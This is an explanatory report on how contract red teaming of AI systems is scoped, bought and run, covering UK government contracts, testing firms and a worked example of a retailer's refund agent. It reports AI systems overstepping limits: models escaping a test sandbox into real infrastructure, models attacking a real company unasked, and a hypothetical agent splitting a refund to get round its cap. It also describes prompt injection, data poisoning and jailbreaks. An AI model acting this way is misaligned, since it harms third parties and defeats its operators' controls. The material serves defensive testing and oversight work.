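# Contract red teaming of AI systems: how tests for misuse and unsafe autonomous behaviour are scoped and prioritised

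## What is contract red teaming of AI systems, and who pays for it?

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary or by building situations meant to make it fail. In contract red teaming, a client pays an outside organisation, the contractor, to do this. Each piece of work, with an agreed target, period, price and output, is called an engagement. The target here is an AI system, meaning either a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) or a product built around one. The clients are AI developers, governments and companies that use AI in their own products. They buy rather different things, partly because they define red teaming differently.

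### Red teaming and its neighbours

Even official definitions of red teaming vary. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer, and doesn't mention an adversary. A 2019 glossary from the University at Albany includes any simulation of an adversary's decisions, even without an attack, as long as someone measures the results and uses them to improve defences.

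People sometimes confuse red teaming with other tests, such as penetration testing. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes a test in which assessors try to get past a system's security features, usually under set constraints. At a bank with a customer-service chatbot, a penetration tester might get two weeks and the design documents for the login page, and look for ways around the login. A red team would start from a possible attacker, such as a fraudster who wants customer records, and take whichever route that person would take, whether the login, the chatbot or a phone call to a member of staff.

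A benchmark evaluation asks every system the same questions and scores the answers in the same way. The bank might send 500 forbidden requests to two models and compare the share that each one answers. When the requests are attacks, testers call this share the attack success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that the rate describes a single session and may change if the test is repeated, and that probes unrelated to banking would distort it for a banking chatbot. Unlike a benchmark, a human red teamer adjusts each attempt based on the result of the previous one.

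An audit compares what an organisation did with a standard or a promise. The bank's auditor would check whether staff ran the tests the bank's own policy requires and whether the records support this, and might never use the chatbot.

Engagements mix these in practice. A contractor that runs and scores thousands of automated simulations is doing something close to benchmarking, with an adversary written into the scenario.

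### From war games to language models

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term "red teaming" from this game to the RAND Corporation, whose Cold War simulations for the US government used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to challenge the assumptions of their own planners and analysts, and by then the term covered this kind of questioning as well as simulated attacks.

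Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The following August, the White House co-hosted a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how participants typed prompts to complete tasks that ranged from getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem to getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. It notes that some experts thought this was closer to stress testing than to red teaming in computer security, because nobody had to break into anything.

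### Two dangers, and the terms for testing them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act in steps, for instance by running commands or sending messages. Suppose a criminal uses one to break into a company. The danger comes from the user, whose instructions the agent follows. Now suppose an engineer asks the same agent to repair a slow database, a job she is entitled to give it. The agent lacks a password, so it breaks into another company's server to get one, though nobody asked it to. The two break-ins might look identical to the victim.

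Misuse is harm caused by a person who uses or manipulates an AI system for a harmful end. Unsafe autonomous behaviour is harmful or unauthorised action by an AI system that no person asked for. The press often calls models that act this way "rogue".

Unsafe autonomous behaviour now looks more serious than it did in 2025, when Sinha, Grimes and colleagues judged in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that systems acting against their developers' intentions posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. In July 2026, as Anthropic recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other cases from the same summer are harder to classify because attacking was part of the models' task. Irregular, a testing firm, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that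 in a handful of runs, models ordered to attack a fictional company targeted a real one, "despite receiving no such instructions".

For either danger, testers start with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, how, with what resources and to what effect. Irregular's exercise assumed a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database and has an AI model to help.

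A capability test measures what a system can do when it tries. In a typical test at Irregular, according to The Indian Express, testers tell the model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever the goal requires. Some goals are impossible, and the score then depends on the techniques the model tries. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that developers switch off their safeguards for such tests. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, meant to stop a system from giving harmful help. The result therefore shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and a separate test is needed to find out whether they would.

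A propensity test measures what a system tends to do when nobody tells it to misbehave. The tester might give an agent an ordinary job, leave somebody else's password within reach, and record whether the agent uses it. Neither kind of test can replace the other, because a model can be skilled at break-ins without tending to attempt them unasked, or the reverse.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI system than without it. In *Three Distinct Categories Of AI Red Teaming*, a post for the security firm HiddenLayer, Sam (2024) asks how much the model adds to what a bad actor could do with the internet and textbooks. Against that baseline, a model that repeats information available in any library can look alarming in a capability test and still give almost no uplift.

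Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a system reads, to make it act for an attacker. The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A* describes a case at a large company where an onboarding agent opened a PDF containing hidden instructions to act outside its role. Rein says its product blocked the action, but it sells protection for AI agents, so the story comes from an interested party. Prompt injection counts as misuse even though the attacker may never have an account on the system and the person using it is often innocent.

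### What the clients want to learn

The developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier labs, want to know before release whether a new model can do something too dangerous to make available to the public, and whether its safeguards hold. Some also hire teams to try to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode everything it learned in training. Sam points out that a thief who had the weights could quickly and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and could then use all of the model's capabilities. Developers also pay for results they can show other people. The Indian Express describes public confidence in the models as one of the aims of such testing.

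Governments have more reasons to want red teaming. They want to know what criminals or hostile states could do with a model that anyone can rent, and they have their own systems to protect. The UK government has used Irregular to help vet the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Spring and Bawa wrote *AI Red Teaming* for CISA, the US agency responsible for the security of critical infrastructure. CISA's partners had begun asking it for penetration tests of language models, which makes it the tester rather than the client. Governments can also require others to test. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to hand over the results of certain red-team tests, including those on biological weapons.

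Most companies that deploy AI products did not train the underlying model and cannot change it much. They want to know whether an outsider could turn the product against them or their customers, and they would rather find out privately. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Rein's researchers showed how they had compromised the shopping agent of one of the five largest US retailers. Sam calls simulated attacks on deployed systems the most common form of AI red teaming. HiddenLayer sells these tests, so the claim calls for some caution, but it is plausible because far more companies use AI than train frontier models. The research firm Gartner, quoted by The Paypers, expects the market for securing AI to reach nearly $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% in a year. That figure includes protective software of every kind, and the share spent on contracted testing is unknown.

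A retailer seldom has reason to test whether the model behind its shopping agent could help somebody make a weapon. It relies on the developer to have done so. The developer, however, cannot foresee every database and payment system to which customers will connect the model. As a result, the red teaming that either company commissions may miss some failures.

### Who does the testing

Specialist evaluation firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan work mainly for the frontier labs. Gray Swan, based in Pittsburgh, attacks leading models before release.

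Security firms with a broader business serve companies in general. HiddenLayer, in Austin, sells red-team engagements as well as software that protects AI systems in use. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that its new funding will go into securing AI coding agents. Luta Security helps companies look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Its chief executive, Katie Moussouris, is unimpressed by the state of AI testing, and told The Indian Express that the industry handles AI as Marie Curie handled radium, with bare hands. Firms that use AI as a tool for red teaming, rather than testing AI systems, do not belong to this group. One example is Armadin, which uses a swarm of AI agents to find weaknesses the way hackers would, according to Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn after new funding* (2026).

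Non-profit research groups study the same dangers, though not always for a client. Palisade Research, in Berkeley, studies what attacks AI systems can carry out. RAND has written with Irregular about how to protect model weights from theft.

Irregular has drawn the most attention of any of them. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, from Google's research department, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. The firm works from Tel Aviv and has about 45 staff, though Nevo put the number at 50 in September 2026 (Globes, *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*). In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding, in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures that valued it at a reported $450 million. A year later, after that summer's incidents, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported a new round, not yet closed, at more than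 three times that value.

Irregular tests how useful a model would be to an attacker and how well the model withstands attacks, according to Kovacs's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports that OpenAI has used the results in the system cards (safety documents that accompany a release) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Before a release, the firm runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and a baseline, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Fifty people cannot read all of that in three days, so software has to do most of the review. Irregular says that manual review is insufficient and that current monitoring tools also need improvement.

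Nevo says that the firm also helps developers train their models to be safer. Clients presumably value this help, but it gives the firm a stake in the models it tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all used Irregular, so a blind spot in its methods could affect four of the largest developers at once.

### The dispute over the term

Specialists disagree about which discipline this work belongs to. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, the established practice of simulated attack on computer systems, and should adopt its habits. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a scan of the surrounding software or a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and host agree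 on aims and limits. The review covers only publications, so it would miss terms that a contractor and client agreed in private.

Their main argument is that attackers go for a product's weakest point, whether or not it is AI, so a team that tests only the model or only the ordinary software does not imitate a real attacker. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice with threat models, rules of engagement (the agreed limits on testing) and the orderly disclosure of flaws, and extending these practices would be cheaper than rebuilding them.

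Opponents reply that AI differs in kind from software, and that imposing the wrong structure during rapid change will hold the field back. They would prefer separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for AI flaws. Their argument has some merit, because programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small code change, whereas image classifiers remain easy to fool with doctored pictures after more than a decade of research. Sinha and colleagues accept this difference but deny that it is unique to AI. They point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general patch. Spring and Bawa go further, describing AI red teaming as third-party evaluation and a subset of ordinary software testing. They also consider unpredictable, dangerous failures nothing new. In 1986, a timing error in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.

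Majumdar and colleagues argue that current red teaming focuses too narrowly on the model and neglects the product, the people who use it and the organisation that built it. Sinha and colleagues make much the same criticism of the focus on the model, so the two groups differ mainly on the remedy. Sinha and colleagues want red teams to imitate real attackers more strictly, whereas Majumdar and colleagues think that security people have already narrowed red teaming too far, to finding ways to break things. They want the team to include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field of use, and to start before anyone builds the system by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. That may be good advice for a developer's own staff, but a contractor who receives a finished model three days before a deadline can do very little with it.

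For misuse, the cyber view seems the more useful guide to an engagement because testers have a human attacker to imitate. It fits unsafe autonomous behaviour less well. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the software itself is then the adversary, and compare it to a disloyal employee. After its own incidents, Irregular doubted that the two are very similar. It said that models pose a very different type of risk from human insiders and have different patterns of normal activity. It also said that most security tools protect an organisation from attackers but do little to protect outsiders from a system the organisation runs.

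## How is an engagement scoped, and what do published contracts contain?

Two documents usually define the terms of an engagement before testing starts. The statement of work sets out tasks, deliverables, dates and payment. The rules of engagement set limits on the testing, including forbidden actions and stop conditions, and list emergency contacts. Together they set the scope, meaning what the contractor may test, by which methods and against which threats, and what is excluded.

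cph-sec's *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, a chapter of an online handbook for AI red teamers, contains sample entries for both. In the sample statement of work, the client wants to know how well a customer-support model resists prompt injection, data leaks and abuse of its plugins (add-ons that let it use other software). The contractor has two weeks in June 2025 and may test only the staging and development environments, copies of the product that real customers never use. It owes the client a risk briefing after one week and a final report three days after the tests end. These documents also protect the contractor, because testing outside the agreed scope counts as unauthorised access and can lead to prosecution under US law.

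### The order of decisions

It makes sense to scope an engagement by starting from the decision the client has to make. The research centre TAIRC, in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, gives the example of a public agency that is considering a small pilot and needs to know whether a system will protect certain information under plausible misuse. A procurement team might instead want to check a seller's claims about its safeguards, which would require different testers and access. If nobody has named the decision and the person who must make it, the contractor can deliver an alarming report that nobody has a duty to act on.

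A client who wants to know how often customers will encounter a failure needs something like a field test, because a successful red-team attack shows only that the failure is possible. TAIRC describes a NIST pilot in which 51 red teamers tried to make AI applications reveal protected information. NIST ran field tests, meant to resemble ordinary use, under a separate protocol.

The scope next identifies the exact system to be tested. A chatbot's answers depend on the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and any filters, memory, documents and tools the operator has attached. If a contractor tests the bare model and the client then launches it with access to customer records, a clean result is weak evidence that the product is safe. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, divides the work into four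 areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure around it and its behaviour while running. A contract for "testing the chatbot" could cover one of these or all of them, at very different cost. Developers don't always disclose every component, and TAIRC recommends recording each gap as a limitation instead of assuming an answer.

The threat model then determines who should do the testing and with what tools. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* compares the choice to a bank hiring people to test its security. Lockpicks may be essential for getting into the building, but they would make a tester who hopes to talk his way past the staff look suspicious. If the tools do not fit the bank's priorities, the test may falsely reassure the bank. The same could happen in AI testing if specialists in jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its refusals) test a model for dangerous help with biology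 but cannot tell whether its answers are correct. A clear objective can also save work. HiddenLayer's *AI Red Teaming Best Practices* notes that if a model cannot produce weapon instructions at all, the controls meant to block them become secondary.

Access ranges from the public interface to the model's weights. A contractor with only the public interface sees roughly what an outside attacker sees. With internal logs, the contractor can also see which tools an agent used, which may differ from what the agent told the user. Testing with the weights matters mainly if the developer publishes them or they might be stolen. The client also has to decide whether the safeguards stay on. If the contract is vague about access, the results are hard to interpret. A failed attack may only mean that the contractor had too little access, and a successful one may have relied on access that no real attacker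 would get.

cph-sec's *Scoping an Engagement* has a long list of questions about permitted actions. Can the model send emails or run plugins? Do attacks hidden in documents count, or only typed prompts? May testers try to deceive the client's staff? Common prohibitions cover live systems, real personal data and floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. When nobody has answered these questions, a cautious tester will skip attacks that a criminal would try, and a bold one may hit a system that belongs to someone else. An AI agent makes this harder, because it can break the rules of engagement without any tester deciding to. The rules therefore need technical barriers behind them, as the incidents of summer 2026 made plain.

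Testers who have to follow detailed rules tend to find only what the client expected. To avoid this, TAIRC recommends that the rules fix the target, the testers' authority and the standard of evidence, but leave the choice of attacks open. That seems right for human testers, but the client may well want to restrict the methods too when an agent carries out the attacks itself.

Stop conditions set out when testers must pause or halt. In the cph-sec sample, testers must report a critical flaw to a named contact within an hour and pause until they hear back. If they find a way to run their own code on the client's machines, they collect the evidence and go no further. TAIRC also recommends naming the person with authority to halt the exercise, because otherwise the decision falls to whoever is running the test. During an automated run of thousands of simulations, there may be no one watching,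 so the software has to apply the stop conditions itself.

A successful test can produce dangerous material, such as a working attack or correct instructions for a weapon. Without a rule for handling it, this material may end up in an ordinary email. TAIRC suggests putting the exact prompts and outputs in a restricted annex while the client publishes a cleaned-up account. It also cites an OpenAI paper on the psychological harm that testers may suffer from long exposure to such material. OpenAI recommends informed consent and support for them. Flaws outside the agreed scope also need a rule. cph-sec tells testers to write them down and talk to the client before going further. Without a rule, a retailer may learn of a flaw in the underlying model and never tell the developer, whose other customers remain exposed.

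The last decisions concern what the client receives and what happens afterwards. TAIRC calls for a written scoring rule before any results exist, since the meaning of "unsafe" can otherwise be broadened to cover whatever the testers found. OWASP advises testing again after fixes. If the contract ends with the report, the client has to check its own fixes, and a patch that blocks one prompt may let close variants through. The contract should also state who may publish the results, which affects how far outsiders can rely on them.

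### The Pattern Labs contract

The UK government publishes notices of its contracts, and several concern AI red teaming. The client is the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and tests frontier models.

In September 2024 AISI hired Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to attack frontier models and develop defences. The contract was worth £459,875 and had a six-month term with an optional three-month extension (Contracts Finder, 2024), which is about £51,000 a month over the full nine months. The firm might produce reports on new attacks and defences, code for both, and experiments to measure how well they work. It might also produce datasets of misuse tasks that a model should refuse, such as writing malicious code or creating media that incites violence.

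According to contract text quoted by PublicTechnology, a news site about government IT, the attacks should be "representative of attacks likely to be seen in the real world". They would probably include prompt injection, data poisoning and adversarial fine-tuning. In prompt injection, an attacker gives the model instructions by typing them or hiding them in a document. In data poisoning, the attacker plants harmful examples in the model's training data, and in adversarial fine-tuning, the attacker retrains a finished model to misbehave. The targets would include the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2.

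The contract specifies the threat model more fully than any other part of the scope. The attacker wants a model's help with a harmful task, such as fraud, election interference or making a biological weapon. The contract excludes attacks meant to interrupt a service or steal users' data. PublicTechnology describes these attacks as more common and less severe, so the exclusion makes sense for a body concerned with national risks. A shop or a bank would probably want to include them and leave out the harmful tasks.

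The contract is less precise about which systems to test. It names ChatGPT and Gemini, which each cover many versions, and Llama 2, which was already out of date when the work began because Meta had released Llama 3 that April.

AISI left much of the remaining scoping until after the contract was signed. In the first month, Pattern Labs had to hold discussions with AISI's safeguards researchers and use them to develop a plan for discovering attacks and delivering results. For the rest of the term, the firm would deliver results continuously and meet an AISI researcher every week. This suits research, because nobody can specify an undiscovered attack in advance, but it gives AISI few specific requirements to enforce. The phrase "steady stream of relevant output" specifies neither a number of attacks nor a success rate, so AISI depends heavily on the weekly meetings. The notice also lists no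 forbidden actions or stop conditions, though AISI may have set them in the plan or in a separate document.

### Misuse and autonomy in other government contracts

AISI signed a second contract with Pattern Labs for the same nine months and nearly the same price, £459,000. According to Contracts Finder, the firm would design tests for capabilities that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can do without AI. It had to justify why its set of tests was comprehensive and why each test was robust, which AISI could check more easily than a stream of output.

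The firm's earlier work for AISI lasted only twelve weeks, from February to April 2024. Contracts Finder describes it in one line as cyber evaluation, safeguarding analysis and advice. The price rose from £195,434 to £293,151 when DSIT changed the end date. Contracts Finder records a similar increase, from £107,166.82 to £160,750.23, for a contract with Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute, for red teaming with human experts. Both increases are exactly 50% of the original price, possibly because UK procurement rules of the time capped certain increases at that level unless the buyer held a new competition.

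DSIT awarded both contracts without a competition. *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, a notice on Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts, gives the reason that only Turing Innovations could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". Find a Tender gives the same reason for the Pattern Labs contract and, in *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024), for a £255,600 contract with the security firm Trail of Bits. Few firms did this work in early 2024, so the reason may be sound, but without rival bids it is hard to judge whether AISI paid a fair price.

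Faculty, a British AI company, received £298,630 to map how attackers might attack selected closed-source systems (those whose developers keep the weights private) and which safeguards hinder them. According to Contracts Finder, the work was meant to help AISI build threat models of abuse, meaning the use of an AI model's capabilities for crime or other undesirable ends. In most engagements the threat model is a step towards a test, but here it was the final product, which AISI could use to scope later work.

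AISI also paid the firm Smarter Society £2.3 million to run a fund that bought evaluations from outside suppliers. The aim was to "massively increase" the number of tests for dangerous capabilities, according to the notice (Contracts Finder, 2025). The notice also mentions research into whether models comply with harmful requests.

The largest award went to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which DSIT chose in July 2025 to study what the notice's title calls the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million, without explaining the difference. This time eighteen organisations bid, and DSIT weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%.

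Only the title of that notice mentions autonomy. An autonomous capability is something a model can do without human help, such as carrying out a long task, so the title points to capability tests. The notice does not mention propensity tests.

| Contract | Period | Value | Danger named in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, guardrails evaluation | From January 2024 | £255,600 | Neither |
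| Pattern Labs, cyber evaluation and advice | February to April 2024 | £195,434, later £293,151 | Neither |
| Turing Innovations, red teaming with human experts | February to May 2024 | £107,167, later £160,750 | Neither |
| Pattern Labs, attacks and protections | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,875 | Misuse |
| Pattern Labs, capability tests | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,000 | Misuse |
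| Smarter Society, evaluation fund | October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million | Misuse, as harmful requests |
| Faculty, threat modelling | November 2024 to March 2025 | £298,630 | Misuse |
| Rethink Priorities, cyber and autonomous capabilities | From July 2025 | £2.5 million estimate, £5 million total | Autonomy, in the title |

More of these notices mention misuse, but the one contract that mentions autonomy is worth more than all the others together. It is unclear how that money is divided between autonomy and cyber work. AISI did treat the two as separate subjects in January 2025, when it invited suppliers to discuss a possible framework worth £19.5 million over three years. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) lists "Cyber Misuse", "Red-Teaming and Safeguards" and "Autonomous Systems" as separate domains, though the notice did not commit DSIT to anything.

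In the United States, NIST's agreement with the contractor Signature Science also centres on misuse. The firm's experts pose as malicious actors to see whether a model gives out information that could help someone harm people, livestock or crops.

### Terms in the order forms

DSIT and a contractor sign an order form, which contains terms that the notices leave out. In DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), Rethink Priorities agrees to supply private capture-the-flag evaluations. In these tasks, an AI model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. "Private" presumably means that the tasks stay unpublished, so that models cannot learn the answers in training. DSIT estimated the first-year charges at £817,500.

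Missing two agreed deliverables in a month counted as a critical failure by Rethink Priorities. The form also provides for service credits, which are deductions for poor performance, but the cap on them was left blank. Either side could end the contract on 31 March 2025 with a month's notice, because DSIT had yet to confirm its budget for the following year. The start date was 3 December 2024, but both sides signed on 12 December. That gap hardly matters for writing practice tasks, but cph-sec advises contractors never to begin work that involves breaking into a client's systems before they have every signature.

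A December 2024 order form for work by Faculty sets terms for ownership and computing costs, though DSIT has redacted the subject and the price. AISI owns whatever Faculty develops. Faculty may reuse it, but must tell AISI first, and AISI can refuse if it has a reasonable justification. This gives AISI some control over the reuse of any new attacks the work produces. Faculty pays for computing power up to a fixed amount, and DSIT pays for anything beyond it. This is sensible, since a contractor who pays the whole computing bill has a reason to run fewer tests.

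The form for Faculty's threat-modelling work contains even less detail. DSIT added no special terms and left the deliverables to a separate specification. All three forms follow a general government template for buying AI services. Their schedules cover matters such as insurance, staff transfers and business continuity, but none is listed for rules of engagement, so any limits on testing would have to be in the specification.

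### What deployers buy

Companies that deploy AI usually need answers about one product, often quickly. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide to choosing a contractor or an automated testing tool. It separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, from agents that use tools.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* says that a contractor testing a simple system should be able to hold long adversarial conversations, adopt different personas and attack the system's document retrieval. The contractor should also repeat its attempts, since results vary between sessions. For an agent, it should also test whether an ordinary user could get the agent to use an administrator's tools, and whether an attacker could plant instructions in the agent's memory.

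Help Net Security reports that OWASP also lists warning signs. Some firms pass off stock collections of jailbreak prompts as original work or promise complete coverage. Others test the model's text but not its tool calls. Ignoring tool calls is a serious fault when an agent can spend money, because it might decline a refund in the chat and still issue it through the payment system. Buyers should ask for reproducible measures, such as the jailbreak success rate for a chatbot or the rate of unsafe tool calls for an agent. They should also ask how long the contractor keeps their data and whether it passes any to other model providers.

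The UK contracts are a poor guide to what a company would pay for such a test. The cph-sec sample lasts two weeks, whereas Pattern Labs had six to nine months, and AISI was buying reusable research as well as attacks. A commercial test's price also depends heavily on its scope. Software can send most of the prompts to a chatbot, but a safe test of an agent needs a working copy of every system the agent can change.

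### An example: a retailer's refund agent

Suppose a clothing retailer wants to launch an agent that answers customers' messages. The agent can read order records and photographs that customers upload, and it can refund up to £100 per payment without a supervisor's approval. The head of customer service must decide by 1 November whether to launch before Christmas. She worries that fraudsters might trick the agent into paying them, and that the agent might exceed its authority while trying to help an honest customer. She commissions one engagement with a separate scope for each risk.

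Much of the paperwork is the same for both. The contractor tests one named version of the model with the system prompt, filters and tools that the retailer plans to launch. If the retailer changes any of these before November, the contractor reruns the affected tests at an agreed price. All testing happens in a staging copy with invented customers and a dummy payment system. Testers may not contact real customers, probe the payment company's systems or flood the service with traffic.

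The testers stop at once and call a named engineer if money moves in a real account, if real customer data appears, or if the agent connects to anything outside the staging copy. They report serious findings to the head of customer service within a day through an encrypted channel, and the retailer passes them to the model's developer if the model seems to be at fault. The contractor delivers its report by 20 October, with logs that let the retailer replay each failure, and retests after the fixes.

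The remaining lines differ.

| Line of the scope | Outside attacker | Unprompted overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A fraudster with a customer account, no inside knowledge and 40 hours to spend | The agent itself, working on an honest customer's request |
| Testers' access | The chat window, photo uploads and two customer accounts | The staging records, the agent's permissions and full logs of its tool calls |
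| Testers may | Lie, pose as other customers, hide instructions in photographs and try again after a refusal | Create obstacles, such as a missing order record, or leave a supervisor's approval code where the agent can read it |
| Testers may not | Use inside knowledge to plan an attack | Ask for a breach of the rules, hint at one or reward it |
| What counts as a failure | A refund or disclosure to which the attacker has no right | Any action beyond the agent's authority, even if the customer is owed the money |
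| Amount of testing | As many different attacks as fit into 40 hours | 300 runs of each situation |

The definition of failure has to differ between the overreach and attacker scopes. Suppose an honest customer returns a faulty £140 coat and asks for her money back. The agent cannot approve £140, so it sends two refunds of £70. She was owed the money, so a test for fraud alone would record no problem. Under the overreach scope this is a failure, because the agent got round a limit without being asked to. If a fraudster had suggested the split, the same two payments would be a failure under the attacker scope. The payment log would look the same in both cases, so the contract has to require conversation transcripts as well.

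The wording of the threat model needs similar care. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists "unauthorised tool invocation" among the key threats for agents. A contractor could take this to mean a fraudster tricking the agent into using the refund tool, the agent using the tool on its own initiative, or both. If the retailer copied the phrase into the contract without saying who starts the action, it might expect both tests but pay for only one.

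The amount of testing differs because the retailer needs different things from the results. A fraudster needs only one working trick and can then repeat or sell it, so the attacker scope favours variety. Overreach may be rare but still costly across thousands of customers, so testing for it takes many runs. If the agent oversteps in 1% of such cases and each run is independent, the chance that every run looks clean is about 82% with 20 runs (0.99^20) and about 5% with 300.

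## How do contractors test for misuse by outside attackers?

A contract that asks only for "misuse testing" could cover any of three questions: whether the model could help an attacker, whether its safeguards stop that help, and whether an outsider can hijack a product that someone else is using. The answers can differ for the same model. For example, a model may be able to break into a network but reliably refuse when a stranger asks. Hidden instructions in a web page may cause even a model with no dangerous knowledge to send a customer's files to a thief.

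The risk a model poses also depends on the assumed attacker. A novice with a harmful aim lacks expertise, which the model might supply. A skilled criminal can already break into companies, so mainly gains speed and volume. A state has experts and money, so it gains little unless the model can do something its experts cannot, or do their work far more cheaply. A model as good as an average security researcher would therefore help a novice a great deal but hardly help a state.

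| Question | Attacker usually assumed | Access for testers | Measure of success | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help an attacker? | A novice in biology; a criminal, a disloyal employee or a state group in cyber | The model with safeguards switched off | Share of tasks or steps completed, or how many more people succeed with the model | Scores beside those of another model, often for a system card |
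| Do the safeguards stop that help? | A patient user with an account, from a novice who copies a jailbreak to an expert who invents one | The public product, sometimes with inside information | Hours needed to find a jailbreak, or share of attacks refused | Reports of flaws, then fixes and retests |
| Can an outsider hijack the product? | A skilled criminal who may have no account | The product with its tools connected | Share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants | A working demonstration, sent privately to the developer |

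### Can the model carry out an attack?

The malicious-employee scenario is a capability test in which a model has to get data out of a company's live production database. Irregular lists the stages as surveying the company's systems, finding and using private keys (secret codes that prove a user's identity), learning how the surrounding network works, extracting the data and trying to avoid detection. The model's instructions include the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find the target. The model also has internet access because real attackers do, but in a few runs this let models attack a real company.

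The test is meant to show whether a model can run such a campaign on its own, so the result measures the model's skill more than how much an actual employee would gain. The stages also depend on one another, so if a model never finds the keys, testers can't tell whether it could have extracted the data.

Irregular needs the baseline model because a success rate depends on both the new model's skill and the difficulty of the invented company's network. If the new model reached the database in 60% of runs, the network might simply have been easy. If a model already on sale reached it in 58%, the release would change little for attackers, but a baseline of 5% would be a serious warning. A baseline can also expose a broken test, since two quite different models that always fail at the same point may have met a fault in the simulation.

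Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on three kinds of task. In attacks on simulated networks, Astra's average success rate was 100% and Sol's was 94%. The rates were 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% for evading defences. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evasion results are probably the most informative, because a score of 100% does not show how much harder a task the model could have managed.

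The choice of baseline also affects the conclusion. Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one measures the developer's progress, but an attacker might prefer an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The strongest open-weight model therefore seems the fairer baseline for a release decision. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

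### How hard is the task?

Timing human experts on every task would cost too much, so Irregular uses a difficulty score to judge what a solved task proves. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes the score, which runs from 0 to 10. Someone who knows the solution rates how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard it is to turn the flaw into a working attack, and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. The total stays close to the highest of the four ratings, so a short program with one very subtle flaw still counts as hard. A newcomer to security research should manage tasks that score below 4, and an experienced researcher those below 7. Tasks from 7 to 8.9 call for an expert, and anything higher calls for the best people in the field.

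Irregular checked the score against results from a 2023 Australian hacking competition. For 16 hand-picked tasks, SOLVE explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each one, measured on a logarithmic scale, and about 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it. That is a good fit for a score that can be assigned without running a competition, although 16 tasks is a small sample. Irregular also concedes that tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models.

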